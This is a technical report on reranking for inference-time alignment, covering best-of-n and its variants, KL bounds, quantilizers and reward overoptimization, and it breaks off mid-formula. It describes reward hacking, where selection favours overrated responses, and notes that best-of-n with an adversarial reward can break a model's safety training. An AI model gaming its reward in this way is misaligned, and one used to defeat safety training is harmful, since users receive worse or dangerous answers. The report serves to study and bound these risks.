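# Inference-Time Alignment by Reranking: Best-of-n Selection, Risk Budgets and Their Costs

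## Sampling several responses and choosing one

Inference-time alignment means getting a language model to give the answers people want, such as helpful, true and harmless ones, at the moment it responds, without retraining it. Reranking is one of the simplest ways to do this. A system draws several responses to the same prompt, a second model scores each of them, and a selection rule decides which one the user sees. When the rule is to return the highest-scoring response, the method is called best-of-n, where n is the number of responses drawn. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, often rely on related techniques.

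### Why one prompt has many answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

To produce a response, the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. A different early pick can change the rest of the response, so ten runs on one prompt will usually give ten different responses, some better than others. The model that supplies these candidates is called the reference model, written π_ref. Its developers have usually already trained it to follow instructions.

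The temperature setting controls how much the draws vary. At temperature zero, the software always takes the likeliest token, so every run gives the same text and there is nothing to choose between. Temperature zero can still be the right setting for a single answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it for the final human evaluations because it gave better summaries than higher settings. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) built a question-answering system that drew up to 64 answers per question, and used a temperature of 0.8 after tuning it against human judgements.

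### Learning a score from comparisons

No company can have a person compare the responses to every query, so developers train a reward model to do it. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The label records only that the second answer was preferred.

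To turn such labels into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the probabilities, and a score of 1.6 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

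The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single score for the whole response instead of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights (the model's internal numbers) to make the observed human choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response people chose. It is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows as the rejected response's score rises above the chosen one's.

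Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries and found that their larger reward model agreed with human labellers on news articles 66.5% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the model was about as good as another person on that test. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When labellers had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

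Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score the reward model gives, from the true reward, which is the quality people care about. The selector has no access to the true reward.

### Changing the weights, or leaving them alone

A developer with a reward model can use it to retrain the language model. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the kinds of response that scored well. Left unchecked, the training would drift towards whatever flaws the scores have, so the usual objective includes a pull back towards the starting point:

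maximise: average proxy reward − η · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution π has moved from the reference model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. η sets the strength of the pull toward the reference model. RLHF works well but is laborious. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day) to train a 6.7-billion-parameter model with RLHF, and a model of that size was small even by 2020 standards.

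Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They started from the RLHF objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/η) and rescales the results to sum to one. Turned round, that relation gives the reward in terms of the two models:

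r(x, y) = η · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term would be hard to compute, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between responses to the same prompt. This leaves an ordinary training loss on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, with the language model serving as its own reward model. DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF. Like RLHF, it assumes that a single score per response can account for people's choices.

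Reranking does not change the model's weights. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) contrasts RLHF, which fine-tunes the language model, with best-of-n, which modifies only the inference procedure. Reranking requires only the ability to sample responses from a model and score them. It can also be combined with other methods, because a system can still draw several responses from a model trained with RLHF or DPO.

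### Best-of-n, step by step

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n responses independently from the reference model.
2. Score each response, together with the prompt, using the reward model.
3. Find the response with the highest score.
4. Return that response and discard the others.

When n = 1, the best-of-n policy is the reference model, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note when formally defining the policy in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

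Suppose the prompt is "The leaves on my houseplant are turning yellow. What should I do?" and n is 4. The responses and scores below are invented.

| Draw | Response | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Water it more. | 0.2 |
| 2 | Plants need light, water and air. | −0.5 |
| 3 | Overwatering is a common cause. Let the top of the soil dry out before you water again. | 1.6 |
| 4 | Great question! Yellow leaves can have many causes, and every plant is different, so it is worth thinking about all of them. | 1.1 |

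The user sees the third response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model's scores imply an 89% probability that a person would prefer it to the second response, but only a 62% probability that they would prefer it to the fourth. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would have chosen the same response if the third had led by a hundredth of a point, or if the scores had been rescaled in any way that preserved that order.

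If the system had stopped after the first two draws in the table, it would have returned "Water it more", which is poor advice for a plant in wet soil. Selection can only return a response that the system has drawn. A reward model with the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues measured might also have given the fourth response 1.8 instead of 1.1, and the user would then have received the longest answer with the least useful advice. Researchers call this reward hacking, where selection favors responses that the reward model scores too highly.

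Nakano and colleagues use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n. Lambert reserves the term for a training method that also samples and scores responses but then fine-tunes the model on the best ones, and so is not reranking.

### From translation to chat models

Choosing among several candidate outputs is older than large language models. In the early 2000s, statistical translation systems could list thousands of candidate translations for a sentence but ranked them with fairly crude measures. *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (Shen, Sarkar and Och, 2004) describes how to rerank a baseline system's list by computing further features of each candidate and using them to pick a new winner. Researchers had already done the same for parsing, which is working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In Chinese-to-English translation, reranking lists of 1,000 candidates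 had raised the BLEU score, an automatic measure of overlap with human translations, from 31.6% to 32.9%.

That is a modest gain, and an experiment by Och, Gildea and colleagues in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* suggests why. To see how well a perfect selector could do with the same lists, they chose from about 1,000 candidates the translation that best matched the human references. This raised BLEU from 31.6% to 45.3%, but that overstates the gain, because the same references were used to choose and to grade. When they graded against references not used to choose, the score rose only from 28.3% to 31.7%, compared with 35.8% for human translators. Even so, the lists contained better translations than the scoring could find. A reranker can fail because the list has no good candidate or because it scores a good candidate too low.

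Translation researchers later replaced the hand-built features with learned estimates of quality. The simplest method in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) returns the candidate with the highest estimated quality, which amounts to best-of-n. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (2024) describes reranking with good metrics as highly effective but says it may take too much computation to use at test time. It also warns that using the same metric to select and grade outputs can skew results, and this applies well beyond translation.

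Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI brought human preferences into the selection, using reward models trained on them to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. They used best-of-n partly to test how summary quality changes as a system selects harder on a given score. Selecting on ROUGE, a standard word-overlap measure for summaries, stopped improving quality sooner than selecting on the reward models did, and people rated the quality it reached clearly lower.

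A year later, WebGPT built a working system around the method. Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations of searching the web, then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers per question and used a reward model to choose the best. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model reached only 58%, and adding it to best-of-n brought no significant further benefit. Best-of-n had 64 attempts at each question while the reinforcement learning system had one, which Nakano and colleagues list as a possible explanation for the difference. They also suggest that, because the web is unpredictable, it helps to make many attempts, since the system can visit many more sites and judge what it found with hindsight.

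### Neighbouring methods, and what to measure

Reranking chooses among complete responses. Token-by-token steering, or controlled decoding, intervenes earlier by changing how the model chooses each next token. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) classifies reranking as parallel scaling, which produces many outputs, and longer reasoning as serial scaling, which produces one much longer output.

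Whether reranking is worthwhile depends on the quality gained, the risk taken and the computation used. Quality gained is the improvement of the selected response over a single draw. Some researchers measure it by average true reward and others by win rate, which is how often the selected response beats one ordinary draw from a comparison model, with ties counted as half a win. Sriraman and Block favour the win rate because, they argue, if all the evidence about quality consists of comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond a ranking of responses.

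The risk in selecting a response is the chance that it is bad despite its high score, or bad for some of the people who read it. An average rating can hide this risk, because a response that every rater marks 3 out of 5 has the same mean as one that half of them mark 1 and the other half mark 5.

Computation spent is the work of drawing and scoring the candidates, and for best-of-n it grows in proportion to n. Raising n also changes the other two quantities, and quality may rise, level off or fall.

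## How selection changes the model's behaviour

Best-of-n changes how often each of the reference model's responses reaches the user. The new frequencies depend on the number of draws and how the scores rank the responses. These frequencies determine how far the system has moved from the reference model and how much more often a rare failure can reach the user.

### Scores as percentiles

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so replacing each score with its percentile does not change which response is selected. The percentile u of a response is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Suppose for now that the model has so many possible responses that no two draws ever tie. The percentile of a single draw from the reference model is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever scale the reward model uses.

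Beirami and colleagues derive the distribution of the winner from this fact. The winner of n draws lies below a level t only if all n draws do, and the chance of that is tⁿ. With n = 4, the winner comes from the bottom half of the model's responses one time in 16. The slope of tⁿ gives the winner's density at each percentile:

density at u = n · u^(n−1)

An ordinary draw has a density of 1 at every percentile, so the density after selection is also the factor by which selection changes a response's frequency. For n = 4, responses at the top become four times as common, those at the median half as common, and those at the 10th percentile 250 times rarer.

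The winner's average percentile is n/(n+1), which is also its win rate against one more draw from the reference model. When the extra draw is pooled with the n candidates, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best. The extra draw therefore beats all the others with probability 1/(n+1), and the winner beats it with probability n/(n+1).

A best-of-n answer wins here if the reward model scores it higher than a single answer. For n = 64 the win rate is 98.5%, but people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single answers only 68% of the time. The rates differ because the scores track people's judgements only loosely and because people often disagree with one another.

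Real models repeat themselves, and the resulting ties lower the win rate. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt: a poor one that it gives 60% of the time, a fair one (30%) and an excellent one (10%). The reward model ranks them correctly. Best-of-4 returns the poor answer only when all four draws are poor, which has a probability of 0.6⁴, or 13%. It returns the excellent answer if at least one draw is excellent, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. It returns the fair answer the remaining 53% of the time. Counting ties as half, the win rate is 76%, compared with 80% from the formula n/(n+1), which assumes no ties. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is a ceiling in general. For a model with two equally likely answers, the win rate never exceeds 75%, however large n is.

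### How far the selected responses move from the model

To find the KL divergence, take each selected response and divide its probability under best-of-n by its probability under the reference model. Then average the logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses. The ratio is the density above, and its logarithm is log n + (n−1) · log u. For the winner of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

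With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For three common values of n, and assuming no ties:

| n | Win rate | KL (nats) | Chance that the winner is in the top 10% | Chance that it is in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 34.4% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 81.5% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 99.9% | 47.4% |

A divergence of 3.17 nats means a typical selected response is about 24 times as likely under best-of-64 as under the model alone. Going from 16 draws to 64 adds 1.34 nats but raises the win rate by only about four percentage points.

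Several papers, including Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, gave this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. With many draws, best-of-n almost always returns the better answer, but the model already gave that answer half the time, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-answer example above, the true divergence of best-of-4 is 0.52 nats and the formula gives 0.64.

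The error comes from treating the percentile as continuous. A common response covers a range of percentiles. Selection favours the top of that range over the bottom, but both ends are the same text, so this part of the shift does not change the output. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) turns this argument into a proof that also covers tied scores and continuous outputs, such as images. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence.

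The formula is looser for some prompts than for others. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. With 64 draws and a δ of one in a million, the error is at most 0.008 nats. Long, open-ended answers are usually varied enough to meet this condition, but short factual ones are not. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, a small Google model, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 draws. They propose an estimate that also uses ε, the reference model's probability of the returned response. This estimate stays close to the formula while nε is small and levels off at log(1/ε) once nε is large.

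This correction favours best-of-n. Researchers treat a small KL divergence as a sign that the system has kept most of the reference model's abilities, and they compare methods by how much reward each gains per nat of divergence. Comparisons that used the formula overstated best-of-n's divergence and so understated its reward per nat.

### The best trade between reward and divergence

Could another rule get the same reward for less divergence? The benchmark is the solution of the RLHF objective, the same one that DPO builds on. Writing λ for 1/η, it is

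π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(λ·r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the rescaling factor. This is the exponentially tilted distribution. To see that nothing beats it, take any other distribution π and rearrange the definitions:

average reward − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/λ = ( log Z − KL(π ‖ π_λ) )/λ

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is largest when π is the tilted distribution.

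Best-of-n comes close to this optimum if the reward is the percentile. In the three-answer example, the tilted distribution with the same 76% win rate gives the poor, fair and excellent answers 14%, 48% and 37% of the time, against 13%, 53% and 34% for best-of-4. Its divergence is 0.518 nats, compared with 0.522 for best-of-4. In their own three-answer example, Beirami and colleagues also found that the two methods produced visibly different distributions with almost identical trade-offs.

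Best-of-n avoids the very worst responses more strictly than a tilt by the percentile u does at the same win rate. Its density, n · u^(n−1), equals n · e^((n−1)·log u), which is a tilted distribution with log u as the reward and λ = n − 1. Best-of-n is therefore exactly optimal for someone who values a response by the logarithm of its percentile, which falls steeply as the percentile approaches zero.

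The common description of best-of-n as nearly optimal holds for win rates but can be badly wrong for average reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with three responses whose probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.086 to 0.239 at a divergence of 0.42 nats, while the tilted distribution reaches the same average at 0.21. Much of best-of-4's divergence comes from returning the middle response half the time, despite its low reward. In this example, best-of-n gets close to the optimum only at around 50 draws.

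Earlier proofs that the two distributions converge for long outputs assumed that the model draws each token independently, which no language model does. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies outputs whose parts depend on one another. It also identifies kinds of reference model and reward for which the two distributions are close.

Even if the tilted distribution is the best trade, sampling from it directly is impractical because a language model writes one token at a time. The software would have to multiply the probability of each possible next token by the average of e^(λ·r) over every way of finishing the response after it. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the number of continuations grows exponentially with the length still to come. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens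 and only ten tokens left, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations. A system can instead draw complete responses and score those.

### Softening the choice, or randomising the number of draws

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ·score), where λ is the selection sharpness. In the houseplant example from the first section, the four scores were 0.2, −0.5, 1.6 and 1.1. With λ = 1, the system returns the best-scoring response 51% of the time and the rambling runner-up 31% of the time. With λ = 5, those figures are 92% and 8%. At λ = 0 the scores have no effect and the user gets an ordinary draw, while a very large λ gives best-of-n. Unlike best-of-n, the method depends on the size of the scores, so a developer who rescales the reward model has to adjust λ too.

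If λ stays fixed and n grows, soft best-of-n converges to the tilted distribution with the same λ. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most

sinh²(λ/2) / n

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. They also show that no better rate than 1/n is possible in general. The shortfall in average reward, relative to the tilted distribution, shrinks at the same rate. For a mild λ of 2, 64 draws guarantee an error of at most 0.022 nats. For λ = 10, the same guarantee would take about 255,000 draws. A sharply tilted distribution puts most of its weight on responses that the model rarely gives, and a sample that does not contain them cannot imitate it.

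*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) bounds the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the reference model. With scores expressed as percentiles, the divergence is at most log( n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−λ)) ). For 64 draws and λ = 2, the bound is 1.90 nats, compared with 3.17 for best-of-64. As λ grows, the bound approaches log n, which is looser than the formula for best-of-n, so the bound is most useful when λ is small.

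Soft best-of-n leaves a developer with two settings to choose. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method with one, which they call best-of-Poisson. The system picks a random number from a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events) with mean μ, adds one so that there is always at least one response, draws that many responses and returns the highest-scoring. For a fixed n, the chance that the winner lies below percentile u is uⁿ. Averaging over the random n turns these powers into an exponential, u · e^(μ(u−1)), and the winner's density becomes

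(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1))

Best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of candidates randomly using a Poisson distribution with parameter μ, produces almost a tilted distribution. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, when scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is less than 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same average reward. They argue that it can stand in for a model trained with RLHF, because changing μ replaces fine-tuning a new model for each value of λ, the strength of the tilt.

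The practical gain over best-of-n is small. To reach an 80% win rate, best-of-Poisson needs 4.7 draws on average and moves 0.618 nats from the reference model, while best-of-n needs 4 draws and moves 0.636 nats. At that setting, best-of-Poisson makes only one draw for about one query in 40, so those queries get no selection. The 0.007 figure applies to scores turned into percentiles, so it does not cover cases where the raw size of the reward matters, like the three-response example of Mayrink Verdun and colleagues.

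Other methods approach the tilted distribution by revising a response repeatedly. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which proposes changes to a response and accepts or rejects each one at random, with probabilities chosen so that the responses follow the tilted distribution in the long run. On two sets of school mathematics problems, this beat both best-of-n and a majority vote among samples. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) tests related samplers that target a sharpened version of the model's own distribution, without an outside score. They improved on ordinary sampling, but best-of-n remained a strong baseline. Samplers of this kind are designed to reproduce a whole distribution, which a user who wants one good answer may not need.

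### Responses the model almost never gives

Let p be the probability that one draw is of a certain type, such as a correct proof or a polite refusal. All n draws miss it with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so it appears among the candidates with probability

1 − (1−p)ⁿ

A response with probability p = 1% has a 3.9%, 14.9% and 47.4% chance of appearing at least once in 4, 16 and 64 draws, the same as the chance that the winner is in the top 1%. Raising the chance of seeing the response to 95% takes about 3/p draws, which is 299 for p = 1% and nearly 30,000 for p = 0.01%. No selection rule can do better than this, even with a perfect reward model. The model must therefore give good responses enough probability, a requirement theorists call coverage. The guarantees for best-of-n in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) depend on it.

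Returns diminish more slowly over a whole set of problems, because p differs from one problem to the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reports that Brown and colleagues studied tasks with checkable answers and found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Each doubling of n then adds about the same number of solved problems. But a problem counts as solved here if any sample is correct, and as the survey notes, a scorer still has to pick that sample.

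Another way to improve the results is to raise p instead of drawing more candidates. *Best-of-Better-N* (Lei, Hsu and Chen, 2026) does this by adding examples to the prompt. The system retrieves high-reward examples relevant to the query, has the reference model rewrite them in the format and style the task requires, and puts them in the prompt before drawing the n candidates. On tests of safety and mathematical reasoning, this method gave better results for the same n and needed fewer draws to reach a given level of performance. If the examples raise p from 1% to 5%, for instance, the chance that 16 draws contain the desired response rises from 15% to 56%. Without the examples, it would take 82 draws to reach 56%.

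The method needs a store of good examples and a longer prompt for every query. The examples also change the distribution from which candidates are sampled, which could make some failures more common. Any measurement of how often the reference model fails therefore has to be repeated with the examples in the prompt.

### A ceiling on rare harms

The same formula limits how often best-of-n can return a bad response. Suppose that one draw in 10,000 from the reference model contains dangerous advice and that a flawed reward model always scores such advice highest. Best-of-64 then returns it whenever it appears among the 64 draws, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁶⁴, or 0.64%. In general, if the reference model gives a bad response with probability p, best-of-n gives one with probability at most n·p, however flawed the reward model is, because the density n · u^(n−1) is never greater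 than n. Similarly, if a harm is measured by a non-negative number, its average under best-of-n is at most n times its average under the reference model.

This guarantee holds, but it is weak at scale. Over a million queries, the reference model alone would give the dangerous advice about 100 times, and best-of-64 could give it up to 6,380 times. The ceiling also applies only to individual responses, so if the harm requires a particular combination of three responses in a row, selection can multiply its probability by up to 64³, or about 262,000. Anyone who can choose the score can deliberately push the probability towards the ceiling. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is effective at breaking a model's safety training. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts at a one-in-10,000 failure has a 63% chance of getting it at least once.

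Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied ceilings of this kind in *Quantilizers* (2016), before language models were in wide use. Taylor was concerned about software that maximises a goal its designers have left incomplete. MIRI's announcement *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, ranks them by the stated goal and chooses at random from the top fraction q. In this report's terms, it multiplies the reference probability of each response in the top fraction by 1/q and sets the rest to zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact version for ties, in which responses tied at the cut-off share the leftover probability in proportion to their reference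 probabilities.

Since no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the average of any non-negative measure of harm rises by at most a factor of 1/q. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the measure is, which matters because the harms in question are the ones the designers failed to write down. The measure must be non-negative because large harms and large benefits could otherwise cancel out in the base distribution. The average would then be near zero, and a multiple of it would not limit the average after selection.

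*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the effect of selection with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, but searching for the most extreme apple might always turn up the rotten one.

A reranker can act as a quantilizer in two ways. It can draw n responses and choose at random among the k best. On average n·p of the draws are bad, and each has at most a 1/k chance of being chosen, so the user gets a bad response with probability at most n·p/k. Choosing among the best 16 of 64 lowers the ceiling in the example from 0.64% to 0.04%. The reranker can also keep drawing until a response passes a threshold score, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction q of the model's responses pass, the accepted response is a random pick from that top fraction, and the search takes 1/q draws on average.

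Setting each rule to a win rate of 80%, with no ties, shows what they trade away:

| Rule | KL (nats) | A rare response becomes at most this many times as likely | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted by percentile, λ = 4.8 | 0.617 | 4.8 | cannot be sampled directly |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.67 | 0.618 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Best-of-n, n = 4 | 0.636 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Rewind-and-repeat, q = 0.4 | 0.916 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

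The rule that stays closest to the reference model in KL divergence has the highest ceiling on rare harms, and the rule that moves furthest has the lowest. KL divergence is an average, so a large increase in the probability of a very rare response hardly affects it. A developer worried about rare disasters should therefore also check the largest ratio. Rewind-and-repeat also needs the fewest draws, which fits Beirami and colleagues' remark that it raises reward more effectively for a given amount of computation. Its weakness is that a fixed score threshold may let through 40% of the responses to an easy prompt but only one in 1,000 on a hard one. For the hard prompt, that would mean a long search and a ceiling of 1,000.

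All these guarantees are multiples of the reference model's own failure rate, p, so they are useful only if p is low. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. For a reranker, one candidate is a model that its developers have tested. But a failure that happens once in a million draws will probably not show up in 10,000 tests, so the developers would have to guess p.

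Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a different objection to Taylor's idea of limiting how strongly a system optimises. It concludes that this would probably not be a cost-effective safeguard, because it holds back all of an agent's planning and not only the harmful part. The arithmetic of reranking supports this, since a cap on how often rare bad responses are returned also applies to rare good ones. If one draw in 100 solves a hard problem, rewind-and-repeat with q = 0.4 returns a solution at most 2.5% of the time, while best-of-64 with a reliable checker returns one 47% of the time.

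## Why drawing more samples can make the answer worse

With a perfect checker, extra draws can only help. But if the reward model makes mistakes, each extra draw could produce either a good response or a bad one that the reward model overrates. Whether extra draws help overall depends on the errors among the very highest scores, and this can change as n grows.

### The highest score is usually an overestimate

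Economists call this problem the winner's curse, which Khalaf and colleagues explain with auctions. Every bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated it, so the winner overpays. Similarly, a response that wins a best-of-n selection has usually won partly on quality and partly because a chance error raised its score.

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error.

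| n | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Both the overestimate and the quality of the chosen answer grow with n, so in this case the winner's curse makes the score misleading without making the answer worse. The overestimate also grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives the standard result that the highest of n draws from this bell curve averages at most √(2 log n), so squaring the number of draws raises that bound by only 41%.

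*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an error that is the same for every response does not change which response is selected.

### Which errors do the damage

Now suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. The score is again quality plus an error. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is correct, for three kinds of error, each with scale 1.

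| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

A correct answer needs an error of 9 to score 10, while a wrong answer needs an error of 10. Under the normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly correct. Under the Laplace distribution, each further unit of error is about 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is, so a higher score adds no evidence that the answer is correct. Student's t distribution has heavy tails, so an error of 100 is only slightly rarer than an error of 99, and a score of 100 is almost no evidence that the answer is correct.

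Drawing more samples moves the winner down the rows of this table. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for errors that are independent of quality, when quality is bounded above and below. As n grows, the quality of the selected answer approaches the best available if errors are normal and rises to a plateau if they are Laplace. If errors are heavy-tailed, it eventually returns to the quality of a single random draw, so if any n does better than one draw, quality must peak and then fall.

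The peak may lie beyond any n a developer would use. In simulations with up to 512 draws, quality eventually began to fall for t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 draws.

Heavy tails alone bring best-of-n back to the average. It can fall below the average if the reward model is more erratic about bad responses than about good ones, and this can happen even with normal errors. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a race between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, their highest score among many draws is roughly μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n). The same formula with μ_w and σ_w holds for wrong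 answers. When correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, the wrong ones catch up at about

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

With a gap of 1 between the means and a σ_c of 1, the wrong answers catch up at about 7 draws if σ_w is 1.5, and at about 3,000 if σ_w is 1.25. The formula is a rough guide to when more draws start to make the answer worse, and the exact peak can be at a different number of draws.

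Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or programming problem. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. More draws can do harm even when the scorer performs well on average. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations where this happened, the scorer put 83% of pairs in the right order.

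### The early measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known early study of the problem, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in 2023. Measuring true reward would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

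For best-of-n, they fitted the gain in gold reward with a simple curve:

gain = a·d − b·d², where d = √KL

The first term is the benefit of selection and the second is the damage from the proxy's errors. Aminian and colleagues note that when experiments select on the true reward itself, gains are roughly proportional to √KL, which matches the first term alone. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a were 1 and b were 0.25, for example, the peak would be at a KL of 4 nats, or about 147 draws. The gain would not return to zero until 16 nats, or about 24 million draws, so overshooting the peak by a few dozen draws would reduce the gain only slightly.

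For best-of-n, this curve's horizontal axis uses the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which Beirami and colleagues later showed is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The gold model is itself an imperfect reward model, so the peak marks where its score starts to fall while the proxy's keeps rising, which may not be where people would find the answers getting worse. The curve can also take shapes other than a rise followed by a fall.

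### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the rise and fall with a formula simple enough to check by hand. Let the true reward at proxy percentile u be proportional to u¹²·(1 − u). Quality then rises with the score up to about the 92nd percentile and collapses above it. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is proportional to

n / ((n + 12)(n + 13))

On a scale where the best response is worth 1, the selected response is worth 0.19 on average with a single draw, 0.68 with 12 or 13 draws and 0.27 with 100. Its average proxy percentile keeps rising, from 50% to 92% to 99%.

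A theorem guarantees that, under three conditions, average true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. First, for any two responses, a larger n must raise the odds of returning the higher-scoring one rather than the other. Second, the rate at which a response's log-probability changes with n must increase with its score. Third, the true reward must be bounded and non-negative. Best-of-n and best-of-Poisson meet the first two conditions, but the theorem gives no guarantee for soft best-of-n.

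These conditions are not enough. Suppose that the answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the score are correct, the answers in the top 1% are also correct, and all the others are wrong. The chance that best-of-n returns a correct answer is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ

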